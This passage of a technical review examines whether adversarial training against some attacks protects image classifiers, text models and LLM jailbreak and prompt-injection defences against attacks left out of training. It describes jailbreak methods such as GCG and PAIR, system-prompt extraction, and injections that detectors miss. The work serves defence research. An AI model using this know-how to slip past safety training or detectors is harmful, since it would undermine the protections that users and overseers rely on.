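Each kind of training worked best against its own attack, but a good deal of robustness carried over. Against the L2 attack, training on per-value changes achieved 37%, compared with 52% for training on the L2 attack itself. None of the L2 attack's changes lay inside the box, so this robustness extended well beyond the region that training had searched. The paper's conclusion that each defence offers poor protection against the other attack is stronger than these figures support. However, even a perfect defence inside the box would not guarantee robustness in the rest of the ball.

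The attacks did move towards the undefended region. After per-value training, the largest change the L2 attack made to any one value averaged 0.2, up from 0.075, so the attack concentrated its changes on fewer values. Araujo and colleagues found a similar shift with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest L2 change that fools the model. The share of its changes that fell outside the box rose from 30% to 71%. This attack reduced accuracy to 0%, but it did the same to the classifier trained on L2 attacks, so the difference in shape can't be the reason it succeeded.

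For other pairs of image attacks, training on one can reduce resistance to the other. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, found that training on strong elastic distortions, which bend the picture, lowered accuracy under all four other kinds of attack they tried. There is also a theorem that, for some kinds of data, no classifier can fully resist two kinds of change at once.

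The same question arises for text, because suffixes and rewordings change a request in very different ways. *MIXAT* explains its defence's robustness to omitted attacks partly by where attacked requests lie relative to each other. It used a language model that turns text into vectors to compare several attacked versions of one harmful request. The version that combined a rewording with a continuous attack was the furthest from the original request and the closest to the GCG version. Training around such points might therefore cover part of the region that GCG reaches. But with only one request, the comparison illustrates this explanation more than it tests it.

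### Learning to beat a weak attack

A model can learn to beat a weak version of an attack without learning to resist a strong one. The clearest cases come from early adversarial training on images, where developers used single-step attacks to save computing time.

Kurakin and colleagues trained a classifier on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, with a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the label the classifier gives the lowest probability. They then tested it with that attack and with iterative versions, which take many small steps within the same limit on total change. These are their accuracy figures for changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255.

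| Test | Undefended | Trained on the one-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| The one-step attack | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| The same attack in many steps | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| FGSM in many steps | 26.4% | 23.5% |

On the training attack, the defended network was nearly as accurate as on clean images. Against the many-step version of that attack, it was only 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the undefended network, and against many-step FGSM it was slightly less accurate. The training also protected the network against the other one-step attacks that Kurakin and colleagues tried, so its success depended on whether an attack took one step or many. They also tried training on many-step attacks but gained nothing from it, and suspected that they would need a much larger network. Mądry and colleagues succeeded with many-step training a year later, on smaller images.

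In a second run, the network trained on FGSM labelled 88.7% of attacked images correctly but only 76.6% of clean ones, even though an attack is meant to lower accuracy. FGSM uses the correct label to work out which way to shift each pixel, and Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the resulting pattern is so simple and predictable that the network learns to infer the label from it. They called this label leaking. The network uses the pattern much as the invented detector uses cue a.

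They found that label leaking vanished when the attack took many steps or did not use the correct label. But *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even in networks trained on attacks that did not use the correct label. It argues that label leaking is a natural result of one-step training, since a small shift in the attack's direction can lower the loss. If so, hiding the correct label from the attack does not fully prevent label leaking.

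#### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, gave a more general account of how one-step training fails. The model's weights determine how it classifies an attacked image, but they also determine which image the attack produces, because the attack follows the model's own gradients. Training can therefore reach a low loss in two very different ways. Write $a(x)$ for the image that the one-step attack produces. Either

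$$L(\theta, a(x), y) \;\approx\; \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; 0$$

and the model really is robust, or

$$L(\theta, a(x), y) \;\ll\; \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

and the attack has become bad at finding harmful changes, which still exist. The training loss is the same in both cases. Researchers call the second outcome gradient masking.

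A one-step attack relies on the loss rising in a straight line as the image moves along the gradient. A network can defeat it by developing small, sharp bumps in its loss around each training image, so that the local gradient points in a direction that doesn't help the attack. Tramèr and colleagues looked for these bumps in the network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. They compared the direction of the one-step attack with that of a many-step attack, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.13 for an ordinary network and 0.02 for Kurakin and colleagues' network. That network also had larger gradients on average, so its loss was not simply flat.

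They then added a random step before the attack's gradient step, to move the image away from the bumps. On the trained network, the error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%, although the total change to the image stayed within the same limit. The error rate on clean images was 22.0%, so the original attack had looked almost harmless. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better against this network than a gradient step.

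Attackers with no access to the trained network also did better than the original attack. One-step images built on a different, undefended network fooled the trained network 36.3% of the time, compared with 26.6% for images built on the trained network itself. Full access should help an attacker, so this kind of result is good evidence that a defence masks its gradients. Images built on the trained network were also less effective against undefended networks, as expected if training had weakened the attack itself.

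Adding the random step to the training attack did not fix the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained a small network this way on handwritten digits. It correctly labelled over 90% of the images from its training attack, but only 18% of those from a 20-step PGD attack.

GCG also follows gradients, so a jailbreak defence could in principle mask them. The results in *MIXAT* show no sign of this. GCG suffixes built on the defended models worked better against them than suffixes built on other models did, which is the opposite of the pattern in the ImageNet network. This is mild evidence, because attacks transferred poorly to most of the adversarially trained models in those tests.

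#### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also make a classifier robust for a while before that robustness collapses. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, called this catastrophic overfitting. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with the 8/255 limit and tested them with a 50-step PGD attack that restarted from ten random points.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
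|---|---|---|
| One step from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The 0% and 44% results differ because the single step began at the original image in the first case and at a random point within the limit in the second. The two networks were almost equally accurate on clean images, so a developer who looked only at clean accuracy would not notice the problem. The collapse in robustness takes only a couple of epochs, or passes through the training data. Until then the network may be reasonably robust, which is why stopping early preserved some robustness. Wong and colleagues could detect the collapse by running a five-step PGD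 attack on a single batch of training images after each epoch. This check takes little compute, and it works because the test attack is stronger than the training attack.

Their explanation resembles the problem with the box and the ball, except that the changes the network misses are also inside the box. A full step from the original image raises or lowers each value by exactly the limit, or leaves it alone, so the network learns to resist only changes of those sizes. When they ran PGD against a collapsed network, PGD tended to find changes of sizes in between. A random start adds those sizes to training, but a 16/255 step pushes the changes back to the edge of the box.

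*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) disputes this account. It argues that the random start helps mainly by making the total change shorter on average, because a straight-line approximation of the loss is more accurate over short distances. It also shows that the random start only partly solves the problem. With the limit doubled to 16/255, training from a random start reached 22.24% accuracy under PGD, against 30.65% for ten-step training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that over a longer training run the random start only delayed the collapse, from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

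Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features it had used for more than one class of image. This would fit the detector example, in which training drops a broadly useful cue for a narrow one, although the loss of features could be a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, say that the field lacks a systematic explanation. They propose that the attack's pattern comes to act like a weak backdoor trigger, a mark in the input that switches the network to a different way of classifying it. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) points out that when the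 collapse comes, "nothing about the training objective got worse", so a developer can't find the problem by watching the training loss.

Chance also affects how well a defence resists an attack it wasn't trained on. Wong and colleagues repeated the random-step training from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* ten times on handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. Accuracy under PGD averaged 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, so some of the networks must have been fairly robust and others hardly robust at all. Their own version averaged 86.21% and varied by less than one point.

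Training against an attack that takes little compute can still produce real robustness. To rule out masking, Wong and colleagues used a method that checks every allowed change mathematically, which is feasible for very small networks. With each pixel allowed to change by at most 0.1, they confirmed that a digit classifier trained with their one-step attack was robust on 96.8% of images, compared with 96.7% for one trained with 40-step PGD. So an attack that looks weak may be good enough for training if its changes cover the whole allowed set, but the developer needs a stronger test to find out whether they do.

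### Examples that go stale

The most damaging change to an input $x$, written $\delta(\theta)$, depends on the model's current weights $\theta$, so it shifts as the model learns. A developer who generates the training attacks only once, on the base model with weights $\theta_0$, trains on $x + \delta(\theta_0)$. The loss on these old examples can fall to nearly zero while $x + \delta(\theta)$ still works against the current model. Further training on the old examples then changes the model very little.

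*MIXAT* tested this by training a static version of its defence. On Zephyr-7B, the union success rate doubled from 12.5% to 25%, and on Llama3-8B it went from 25% to 52.5%. In the paper's full table, the rises are from 15% to 25% and from 25% to 55%, apparently because that table also includes human-written jailbreaks. The success rates for the separate attacks come from the full table.

| Model and training | Plain request | PAP | TAP | PAIR | AutoDAN | GCG | Human-written | At least one |
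|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, regenerated attacks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 5 | 15 |
| Zephyr-7B, fixed attacks | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 | 20 | 2.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 25 |
| Llama3-8B, regenerated attacks | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 22.5 | 0 | 25 |
| Llama3-8B, fixed attacks | 12.5 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 30 | 5 | 40 | 25 | 55 |

The static version was weaker against attacks across the suite. On Zephyr, GCG did slightly worse against it, and PAIR replaced GCG as the most successful attack. On Llama3-8B, every attack did better, and PAIR, human-written jailbreaks and TAP all gained more than GCG. PAP did better on both models even though rewordings made up half of the training mixture. An attack can therefore succeed even when the mixture includes it, because the model trained only on old examples.

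The continuous attack is probably the part that became outdated, because the shift it adds to the rewordings depends on the weights of the model in training. The rewordings don't depend on those weights, since another language model writes them. *MIXAT* did not test the two parts separately.

The Zephyr result is not very reliable because each model was tested on only 40 requests in one static run. The increase from 15% to 25% is four requests, and the ten Zephyr mixtures with different shares of rewordings had scored anywhere from 5% to 22.5%. The increase of twelve requests on Llama3-8B is much harder to attribute to chance.

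*Ensemble Adversarial Training* seems to be a partial exception. Tramèr and colleagues added attacks built on other networks, whose weights never changed, to their classifiers' training. A classifier can't weaken these attacks by masking its own gradients. Against the most effective attack built on networks that training had not used, one classifier's error rate fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. But against many-step attacks built directly on the classifier, the error rate stayed about the same.

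These two findings are compatible. The fixed attacks helped against attackers who also build their images on some other network, but not against an attacker who has the finished weights and can search for whatever still works. GCG represents this second kind of attacker in the *MIXAT* tests. A developer who uses fixed attacks risks their becoming outdated as the model changes. Regenerated attacks stay current, but the model can learn to make them weaker. Regenerating the attacks with a strong, many-step search reduces both risks but takes much more computing.

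### When the weakness is concentrated

None of this means that every omission leaves a conspicuous gap. Let $u_k$ be the ASR of the omitted attack $k$ on the undefended model, and let $t_k$ be the fraction of its successes that training on the other attacks removes. Its ASR on the defended model is then

$$s_k = u_k\,(1 - t_k)$$

The omitted attack $k$ stands out as the main weakness only if it is strong (high $u_k$), the training transfers poorly to it (low $t_k$), and the training protects against the rest of the suite.

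MixAT on Llama3-8B meets all three conditions. Transfer removed only about half of GCG's successes, and almost no other attack in the main suite still worked. Human-written jailbreaks were also absent from the training mixture and had been far stronger than GCG, but transfer removed all their successes. BEAST, the other suffix attack, had succeeded on only 12.5% of requests against the undefended model, so leaving it out could hardly have opened a large gap even with no transfer.

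If the training also fails against other attacks, the omitted attack no longer stands out. Against the static version on Llama3-8B, GCG was still the most successful attack, with a 40% success rate, but PAIR reached 30% and human-written jailbreaks 25%. Adding GCG to that training mixture would leave most of the vulnerability unfixed.

One-step training from the original image is the extreme case. The network resists its training attack almost perfectly, but many-step PGD fools it every time, even though both attacks are allowed the same perturbations. A developer can measure an attack's strength on the undefended model, and can use the training attacks to check whether the training worked. It is harder to predict whether the defence will transfer to an omitted attack, because that depends on which features the model happened to learn. The only direct way to measure transfer is to run the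 omitted attack on the finished model.

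## When robustness carries over to an attack left out

Training on some attacks can protect a model against others, as MixAT's results against TAP and AutoDAN showed. Researchers have measured this transfer on images, misspelt text, internet domain names and prompts. Their results range from almost complete protection to none, and in some cases the training made the model weaker.

### Image attacks

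Kang and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, using one kind of attack at one maximum size for each network. They tested every network against 32 attacks, made up of five kinds at six or seven sizes each. Three kinds limit the pixel changes, one by the largest single change, one by L2 size, and one by L1 size (the sum of the changes, ignoring sign). The fourth alters the values JPEG compression would store, and the fifth bends the picture.

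Training on strongly bent pictures had weakened the networks against other kinds of attack, but training on L2 attacks did much better. Compared with networks trained on per-value attacks, the L2-trained networks were slightly less accurate under per-value attacks but more accurate under the other four kinds. L2 attacks can therefore be a better general choice for training than per-value attacks, which were the usual choice at the time.

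The sizes of the attacks affect how well robustness appears to carry over. Kang and colleagues showed this by deliberately choosing mismatched ranges of sizes, which made the L1 and bending attacks look stronger than they had in the full results. Researchers who test each attack at a single size could easily mistake a difference in strength for a failure of robustness to carry over.

Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, tried to improve the transfer of robustness to omitted attacks by treating each attack as a domain. A domain is a source of data with its own statistical properties, such as the scans from one hospital. Attacks do leave distinct traces, since a network they trained to identify which of nine attacks had altered an image was right 45.1% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

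Ordinary training on several attacks minimises their average loss. Ibrahim and colleagues added a penalty for differences between attacks:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L_k(\theta) \;+\; \beta \, \operatorname{Var}_k\big(L_k(\theta)\big)$$

Here $L_k$ is the loss on attack $k$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose one model has losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2 on three attacks, and another has 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Both average 0.6, so ordinary training does not favour either. The variances are 0.187 and 0.007, so the penalty is much smaller for the second model. The hope is that a model that resists all its training attacks about equally relies less on tricks that work against only one of them.

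The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that three of their networks labelled correctly. The first trained on per-value PGD alone. The other two trained on clean images and three attacks: per-value PGD, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, which also looks for a small change that fools the model. AutoAttack is a bundle of attacks, some of which need no gradients. The last row counts only images that the network labels correctly under every pixel-limited attack in the suite.

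| Test | PGD alone | Average of three attacks | Average plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 80.8 | 80.0 | 76.8 |
| Per-value PGD | 47.3 | 34.4 | 48.1 |
| Per-value PGD, harder version | 28.9 | 16.9 | 28.2 |
| AutoAttack, per-value limit | 44.8 | 33.5 | 43.1 |
| Recolouring | 50.5 | 24.5 | 63.5 |
| Bending | 12.1 | 4.0 | 31.8 |
| All pixel-limited attacks | 16.9 | 14.2 | 23.5 |

Several of the attacks that Ibrahim and colleagues call unseen are harder versions of attacks used in training, so results on them show little about robustness to new kinds of change. Recolouring and bending are better tests, because no network trained on anything like them. The penalty raised accuracy under bending from 4.0% to 31.8%, a large gain, but most images were still misclassified.

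However, the plain average is a weak baseline. The network trained on PGD alone beat it under every attack in the table, so a wider mixture gave less transfer here. Compared with that PGD-only network, the attacks on which the penalty does better are recolouring, bending and Carlini–Wagner, and its training mixture included Carlini–Wagner.

The penalty can also reduce transfer. In a test on handwritten digits, Ibrahim and colleagues trained a network on three versions of PGD. Adding the penalty raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.9% to 40.6% but lowered it under Carlini–Wagner, another omitted attack, from 59.9% to 41.4%.

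### Leaving out each attack in turn

A leave-one-out test repeats the training once for each attack, leaving out a different one each time, so it can show whether transfer depends on which attack is missing. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, ran one with ten ways of distorting words, such as shuffling letters, dropping vowels, inserting symbols and spelling by sound. They used the language model RoBERTa, fine-tuned for three tasks: labelling parts of speech, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and spotting toxic comments.

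The table gives the average improvement over a model with no adversarial training, in percentage points of its score on clean text.

| Training | Parts of speech | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the attack tested | 16 | 20 | 12 |
| On all the other attacks | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| On one other attack | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Training on all the other attacks gave a quarter of the full benefit on the first task, half on the second and three-quarters on the third. It beat training on a single substitute attack on all three tasks, so variety helped. Even a single substitute did well on toxic comments. Adversarial training also improved the scores on clean comments, so part of that gain probably comes from better handling of messy text in general.

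These attacks are mild in that they distort words at random, regardless of which distortions fool the model. An attacker who searched for distortions that still work would do better against all three kinds of training.

Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024), in *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification*, used attacks that do search for inputs the classifier gets wrong. Malware often finds its controller by trying many algorithm-generated domain names. Defenders train classifiers to spot these names, and attackers look for ones that the classifier will pass as ordinary.

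Their 32 attacks combine five gradient-based searches, including BAT, with six ways of converting the result into a valid name, plus two attacks that swap characters directly, HotFlip and MaskDGA. They trained one classifier on all 32 attacks and thirteen more that each left out one search, one conversion method or one character-swapping attack. The table shows selected miss rates, the percentage of malicious names classified as benign.

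| Attack tested | Omitted from training | Miss rate, nothing omitted | Miss rate after omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskDGA | MaskDGA | 77% | 92% |
| PGD, L2 limit | PGD, L2 limit | 29% | 46% |
| HotFlip | HotFlip | 96% | 99% |
| BAT, L2 limit | BAT, L2 limit | 80% | 79% |
| Carlini–Wagner | Carlini–Wagner | 34% | 33% |
| BAT, L2 limit | PGD, per-value limit | 80% | 29% |
| Carlini–Wagner | The conversion method it used | 34% | 97% |

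Omitting MaskDGA from training left the classifier more vulnerable to that attack, and it also missed 71% of the ready-made names from the attack's original release, instead of 48%. Omitting BAT or Carlini–Wagner did not change how well the classifier resisted the omitted attack, presumably because the remaining attacks explored similar names. HotFlip beat the classifier whether or not it was in the training mixture, and including it lowered the miss rate by only three percentage points.

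In the last two rows, leaving out one attack greatly changed resistance to another. Both figures come from the first of five runs on different splits of the data. Across all five runs, Drichel and colleagues found that leaving out per-value PGD improved resistance to BAT in only two, and the jump from 34% to 97% was by far the largest improvement. They concluded that training had settled into different solutions in different runs, some much more vulnerable than others. A single leave-one-out run can therefore be wrong by 50 points or more in either direction.

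The threat model also makes perfect scores impossible. Malware can use almost any valid name, so a search will eventually produce names that look just like ordinary ones. A classifier that sees only the name should accept those.

### Detectors that learn the dataset

Reported scores for detectors of malicious prompts are often near-perfect. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested whether such scores hold up on prompts from a dataset the detector was not trained on. He collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets covering jailbreaks, prompt injections, plain harmful requests, attempts to extract hidden information, and ordinary text. His detectors were simple classifiers that used the internal activity of a language model as it processed the prompt.

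The usual test, cross-validation, trains a detector on part of every dataset and tests it on the rest. Fomin compared this with leaving out one whole dataset at a time. His main metric was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Gap in points |
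|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama, the detector ranked 0.4% of pairs wrongly in the first test and 8.8% in the second, about 22 times as many.

Some of the loss is false alarms. The Enron emails in the collection contain no attacks, and the detector's accuracy on them fell from 99.2% to 82.6% when training left them out. Leaving out a dataset also differs from leaving out an attack family, since other datasets in the mixture may contain the same attack in a different format. The gap therefore measures how much worse the detector does on unfamiliar material in general, including unfamiliar attacks.

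The way people build these collections lets detectors learn shortcuts. Of the 17 datasets that Fomin used for scoring, after merging two, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only ordinary ones. In those eleven, any feature that identifies the dataset, such as the layout of an email, also shows whether the prompt is malicious. A classifier that he trained to identify the source of each prompt was right 96.6% of the time. A detector trained on such data can therefore rely on a dataset's style, just as the detector in the invented example relied on its cue.

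To find the shortcuts, Fomin split the models' internal activity into separate features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool meant to give each feature a single meaning. He then checked how much of its weight each feature kept when one dataset was missing:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Feature $j$ has weight $w_j$ after training on every dataset and $w_j^{(-i)}$ after training without dataset $i$. The ratio $r_j$ compares these weights, and a value near 1 means the feature is useful whichever dataset is left out. One feature that looked like a good sign of an attack kept only 3% of its weight when one dataset was left out. With a cut-off of $r_j = 0.5$, 28% of the top 50 features were shortcuts for Llama and 44% for Gemma. Other reasonable cut-offs put the Llama figure anywhere from 14% to 56%.

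Deleting all 14 shortcuts from the Llama detector changed its AUC by only 0.1 points. Other features made up for them, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. He also removed the directions in the model's activity that best identified the dataset. Detection of one prompt-injection dataset rose by 21.4 points, detection of another fell by 34.4, and the overall result got slightly worse. The signs of where a prompt came from seem to overlap with the signs of an attack, which makes it hard to remove one without the other. He tried seven standard remedies in all, and the best gained 0.7 points.

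Detectors that companies have released show similar unevenness. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set the alarm thresholds of three prompt-injection detectors on one clean dataset, aiming for 1% false alarms, and kept them fixed for the other datasets. The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%. All three detectors let through document-hidden injections that told the assistant to change how it answers, for example by replying in another language. Biswas traced this to a reliance on harmful wording, which such instructions lack. The detectors gave the attacks they missed an average probability of at least 99% of being harmless, so sending borderline scores to a human reviewer would catch almost none of these attacks.

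### Two near-perfect results

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a defence built to stop users from extracting an application's hidden instructions. The researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn. On average, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the omitted attacks, with no false alarms.

AdvGuard links each query to the most similar earlier one in the session, which builds up a graph. A neural network then classifies unusually large groups of linked queries, using only the strength and arrangement of the links. The network is not given the queries' wording, so it cannot learn the phrases typical of an attack family. This explains much of why its robustness carries over to an attack left out of training.

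The four families produce queries in different ways: one uses paraphrases, another an optimiser, a third a trained attacking agent, and the last random mutation. But they all tend to send many closely related queries, the pattern AdvGuard checks for, so in this respect the omitted family is hardly new. The transfer may be real, but it does not show that AdvGuard could stop an attack that succeeds in a few unrelated questions. The graph stage begins only once a group contains 30 queries. Before that, AdvGuard relies on a separate classifier of single prompts, which caught 69% of attacks when Nayan and colleagues tested it alone on streams of ordinary conversation.

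The ordinary prompts also matter. In the leave-one-out test, the training and test prompts came from the same pool without overlapping. When Nayan and colleagues instead mixed attacks into real chatbot conversations, the false-alarm rate rose to 3.4%. They held out no attack family in that test, so the more varied conversations probably caused the rise.

Besides fixed prompts, Nayan and colleagues also tested two attacks that ran against the live defence and could adjust their queries after each reply or refusal. These attacks recovered the exact hidden instructions in 73% to 95% of cases without a defence, and in at most 1% with AdvGuard. This is good evidence that AdvGuard resists attackers who react to the application's answers. However, neither attack was designed to break up the pattern of similar queries. Nayan and colleagues argue that disguising this pattern would require many more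 queries, but they did not test this.

The other strong result comes from *AttentionSwitch*, which adjusts the strength of selected attention heads (components that pass information between words) inside a language model. Its main experiment trained on three families of attack and tested nine attacks, six of which were left out of training. With 120 training examples, the share of attacks that the model rejected rose from 43.2% to 97.4% on OpenChat-3.5 and from 61.7% to 98.5% on a DeepSeek model. In an earlier comparison, training on plain harmful requests alone worked about as well as training on all three families.

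A high rejection rate alone is weak evidence of a good defence, because a model that refuses everything resists every attack. The paper's comparisons on OpenChat-3.5 show how much this matters. ASGuard is another defence that rescales attention heads.

| Defence | Attacks rejected | Ordinary requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 99.4% |
| *AttentionSwitch* | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| ASGuard | 97.6% | 70.8% |
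| Fine-tuning the whole model | 99.6% | 10.8% |

The last column casts doubt on the transfer from fine-tuning the whole model, which otherwise looks like the best case. *AttentionSwitch* passes this check, so its model has learned to separate most of these attacks from ordinary requests.

However, the attacks may have been fairly easy, since undefended Llama-3.1 rejected 87.5% of the prompts. The 2.65% of prompts that got through on OpenChat-3.5 could also all belong to one attack, which would then succeed about 24% of the time if the nine attacks contributed equally many prompts.

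### What a guarantee would require

Experiments cannot show that a defence will withstand an attack nobody has run. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) worked out what a developer would have to assume to guarantee robustness against such an attack.

Let $\mathcal{S}(x)$ be all the inputs that known attacks can reach from $x$, and let $\mathcal{T}(x)$ be a larger set that includes what unknown attacks can reach. Think of the network as a feature extractor $h$, which turns the input into a list of numbers, followed by a final classifier. The variation of $h$ is the furthest that an attacker can move those features, averaged over inputs:

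$$V_{\mathcal{T}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_x \max_{x_1, x_2 \in \mathcal{T}(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert$$

Suppose the loss rises by at most $\rho$ for each unit that the features move. Take the worst input in $\mathcal{T}(x)$ and any input in $\mathcal{S}(x)$. Both lie in $\mathcal{T}(x)$, so their features differ by no more than the maximum in the formula, and their losses by no more than $\rho$ times that. Averaging over inputs gives

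$$L_{\mathcal{T}} \le L_{\mathcal{S}} + \rho\, V_{\mathcal{T}}(h)$$

where $L_{\mathcal{S}}$ and $L_{\mathcal{T}}$ are the average worst-case losses under the known and the larger set of attacks.

The developer cannot measure $V_{\mathcal{T}}(h)$, because the unknown attacks are unknown. So the theory assumes a link between the two sets. There must be a function $s$, which shrinks to zero as its input does, such that $V_{\mathcal{T}}(h) \le s(V_{\mathcal{S}}(h))$ for every feature extractor under consideration. In words, features that barely move under the known attacks must also barely move under the unknown ones. The bound then becomes

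$$L_{\mathcal{T}} \le L_{\mathcal{S}} + \rho\, s(V_{\mathcal{S}}(h))$$

and everything in it except $s$ concerns attacks that the developer has. This suggests a training method, variation regularisation, which adds a multiple of $V_{\mathcal{S}}(h)$ to the training loss.

Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the attacks. If the features are a linear function of the input and the unknown attack makes the same kind of change at twice the size, the features move exactly twice as far, so $s(v) = 2v$ works. But if the known attacks alter only the left half of an image and the unknown one also alters the right half, a network could ignore the left half. Its features would then not move under the known attacks but could move a long way under the unknown one, and no function $s$ could connect the two distances.

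Suffixes and rewordings may be closer to the second case. A model could learn features that are unaffected by strings of odd characters but change a lot when someone rephrases the request. The guarantee would not cover rewordings unless the developer had an independent reason to rule this out.

Training also has to estimate $L_{\mathcal{S}}$ and $V_{\mathcal{S}}(h)$ by running attacks. If those attacks search poorly, both estimates will be too low and the calculated bound may be false. Variation regularisation can still be worth trying when no guarantee applies, because it discourages the model from reacting strongly to changes that shouldn't matter.

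### What predicts transfer

In these studies, robustness is most likely to carry over when the omitted attack exploits a weakness that the training attacks also exploit. Drichel and colleagues examined the names that had fooled their undefended classifier and found that many contained hyphens or were unusually long, both of which were rare among the malicious names in the training data. They then wrote two simple attacks, one that fills names with hyphens and one that lengthens them. The undefended classifier missed 99.9% of the hyphenated names and 96.0% of the lengthened ones. After adversarial training that included neither attack, it missed 40.0% and 2.4%.

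Adding 32 attacks to the training mixture did not help the same classifier detect two older attacks. Its miss rate stayed at 74% for DeceptionDGA and went from 79% to 80% for KhaosDGA. The training repaired the weaknesses that the 32 attacks happened to exploit, but not the ones that these two exploit.

Attacks that make similar changes often exploit the same weakness, so similarity is a useful first guess at whether robustness will carry over. Eger and Benz found that training on one distortion that removes or replaces characters mostly protected against others of that kind. The two kinds of letter-shuffling formed a second such group. Spelling by sound belonged to neither group, and on the part-of-speech task, training on any other single distortion made the model one or two points worse on text spelled by sound.

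Transfer between two attacks can also be stronger one way than the other. On the same task, training on natural typing errors improved the score under heavy insertion of symbols by 29.6 points, while training on inserted symbols improved the score under heavy typing errors by 2.3 points. The gain from training on typing errors was 6.7 points at a medium level of distortion, so its exact size is uncertain, but the direction was the same.

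The family an attack belongs to is a poorer guide to whether robustness will carry over. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of harmful requests, but when Fomin left each out of training in turn, the Llama detector caught 90.8% of the AdvBench requests and 42.8% of the HarmBench ones.

The model a defence is applied to matters at least as much. On one dataset of injections hidden in the output of software tools, Fomin's method caught 98.9% of the omitted attacks when it read the activity of Llama-3.1-8B, but none when it read the activity of Qwen-3.5-2B. A developer who moves a defence to a new model would therefore have to measure again how well it catches omitted attacks.

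## What adding the missing attack repairs and costs

Training on the omitted attack worked in both experiments that compared training with and without one attack, one on GCG suffixes and the other on two-stage tampering. Developers still have to decide how to combine the new attack with the old ones, and a bad choice can undo earlier protection.

### Ways to combine attacks

The simplest method averages the loss over all $K$ attacks. An alternative trains only on whichever attack does the most damage to each example:

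$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(\theta, a_k(x), y) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{k} L(\theta, a_k(x), y)$$

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained image classifiers on either the average loss across attacks or the maximum loss. The average can be low while one attack still works. Training on the maximum avoids this by focusing on the attack that works best. Both methods run every attack on every example, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks. Picking one attack at random for each example takes less computation. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, report that this random method withstands the whole set of attacks slightly better than averaging does, but no better than training on the worst attack. Training on the worst attack loses more accuracy on clean images.

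In all of these methods, each attack searches alone. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, let the attacks share one search, which they call multi steepest descent:

$$\delta_p^{(t+1)} = P_p\big(\delta^{(t)} + v_p(\delta^{(t)})\big), \qquad \delta^{(t+1)} = \arg\max_{\delta_p^{(t+1)}} L\big(\theta, x+\delta_p^{(t+1)}, y\big)$$

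Here $\delta^{(t)}$ is the change to the image after $t$ steps, and $p$ is the type of limit on that change, such as per-value or L2. At each step the method tries one move of every type. $v_p$ is the move that raises the loss fastest for its size, and $P_p$ pulls the result back within the limit for type $p$. The search continues from whichever result has the highest loss, so it can switch types partway through and reach images that no single attack would have found. The method requires attacks that can be alternated in small steps on the same input, so it would be hard to use with persuasive rewordings.

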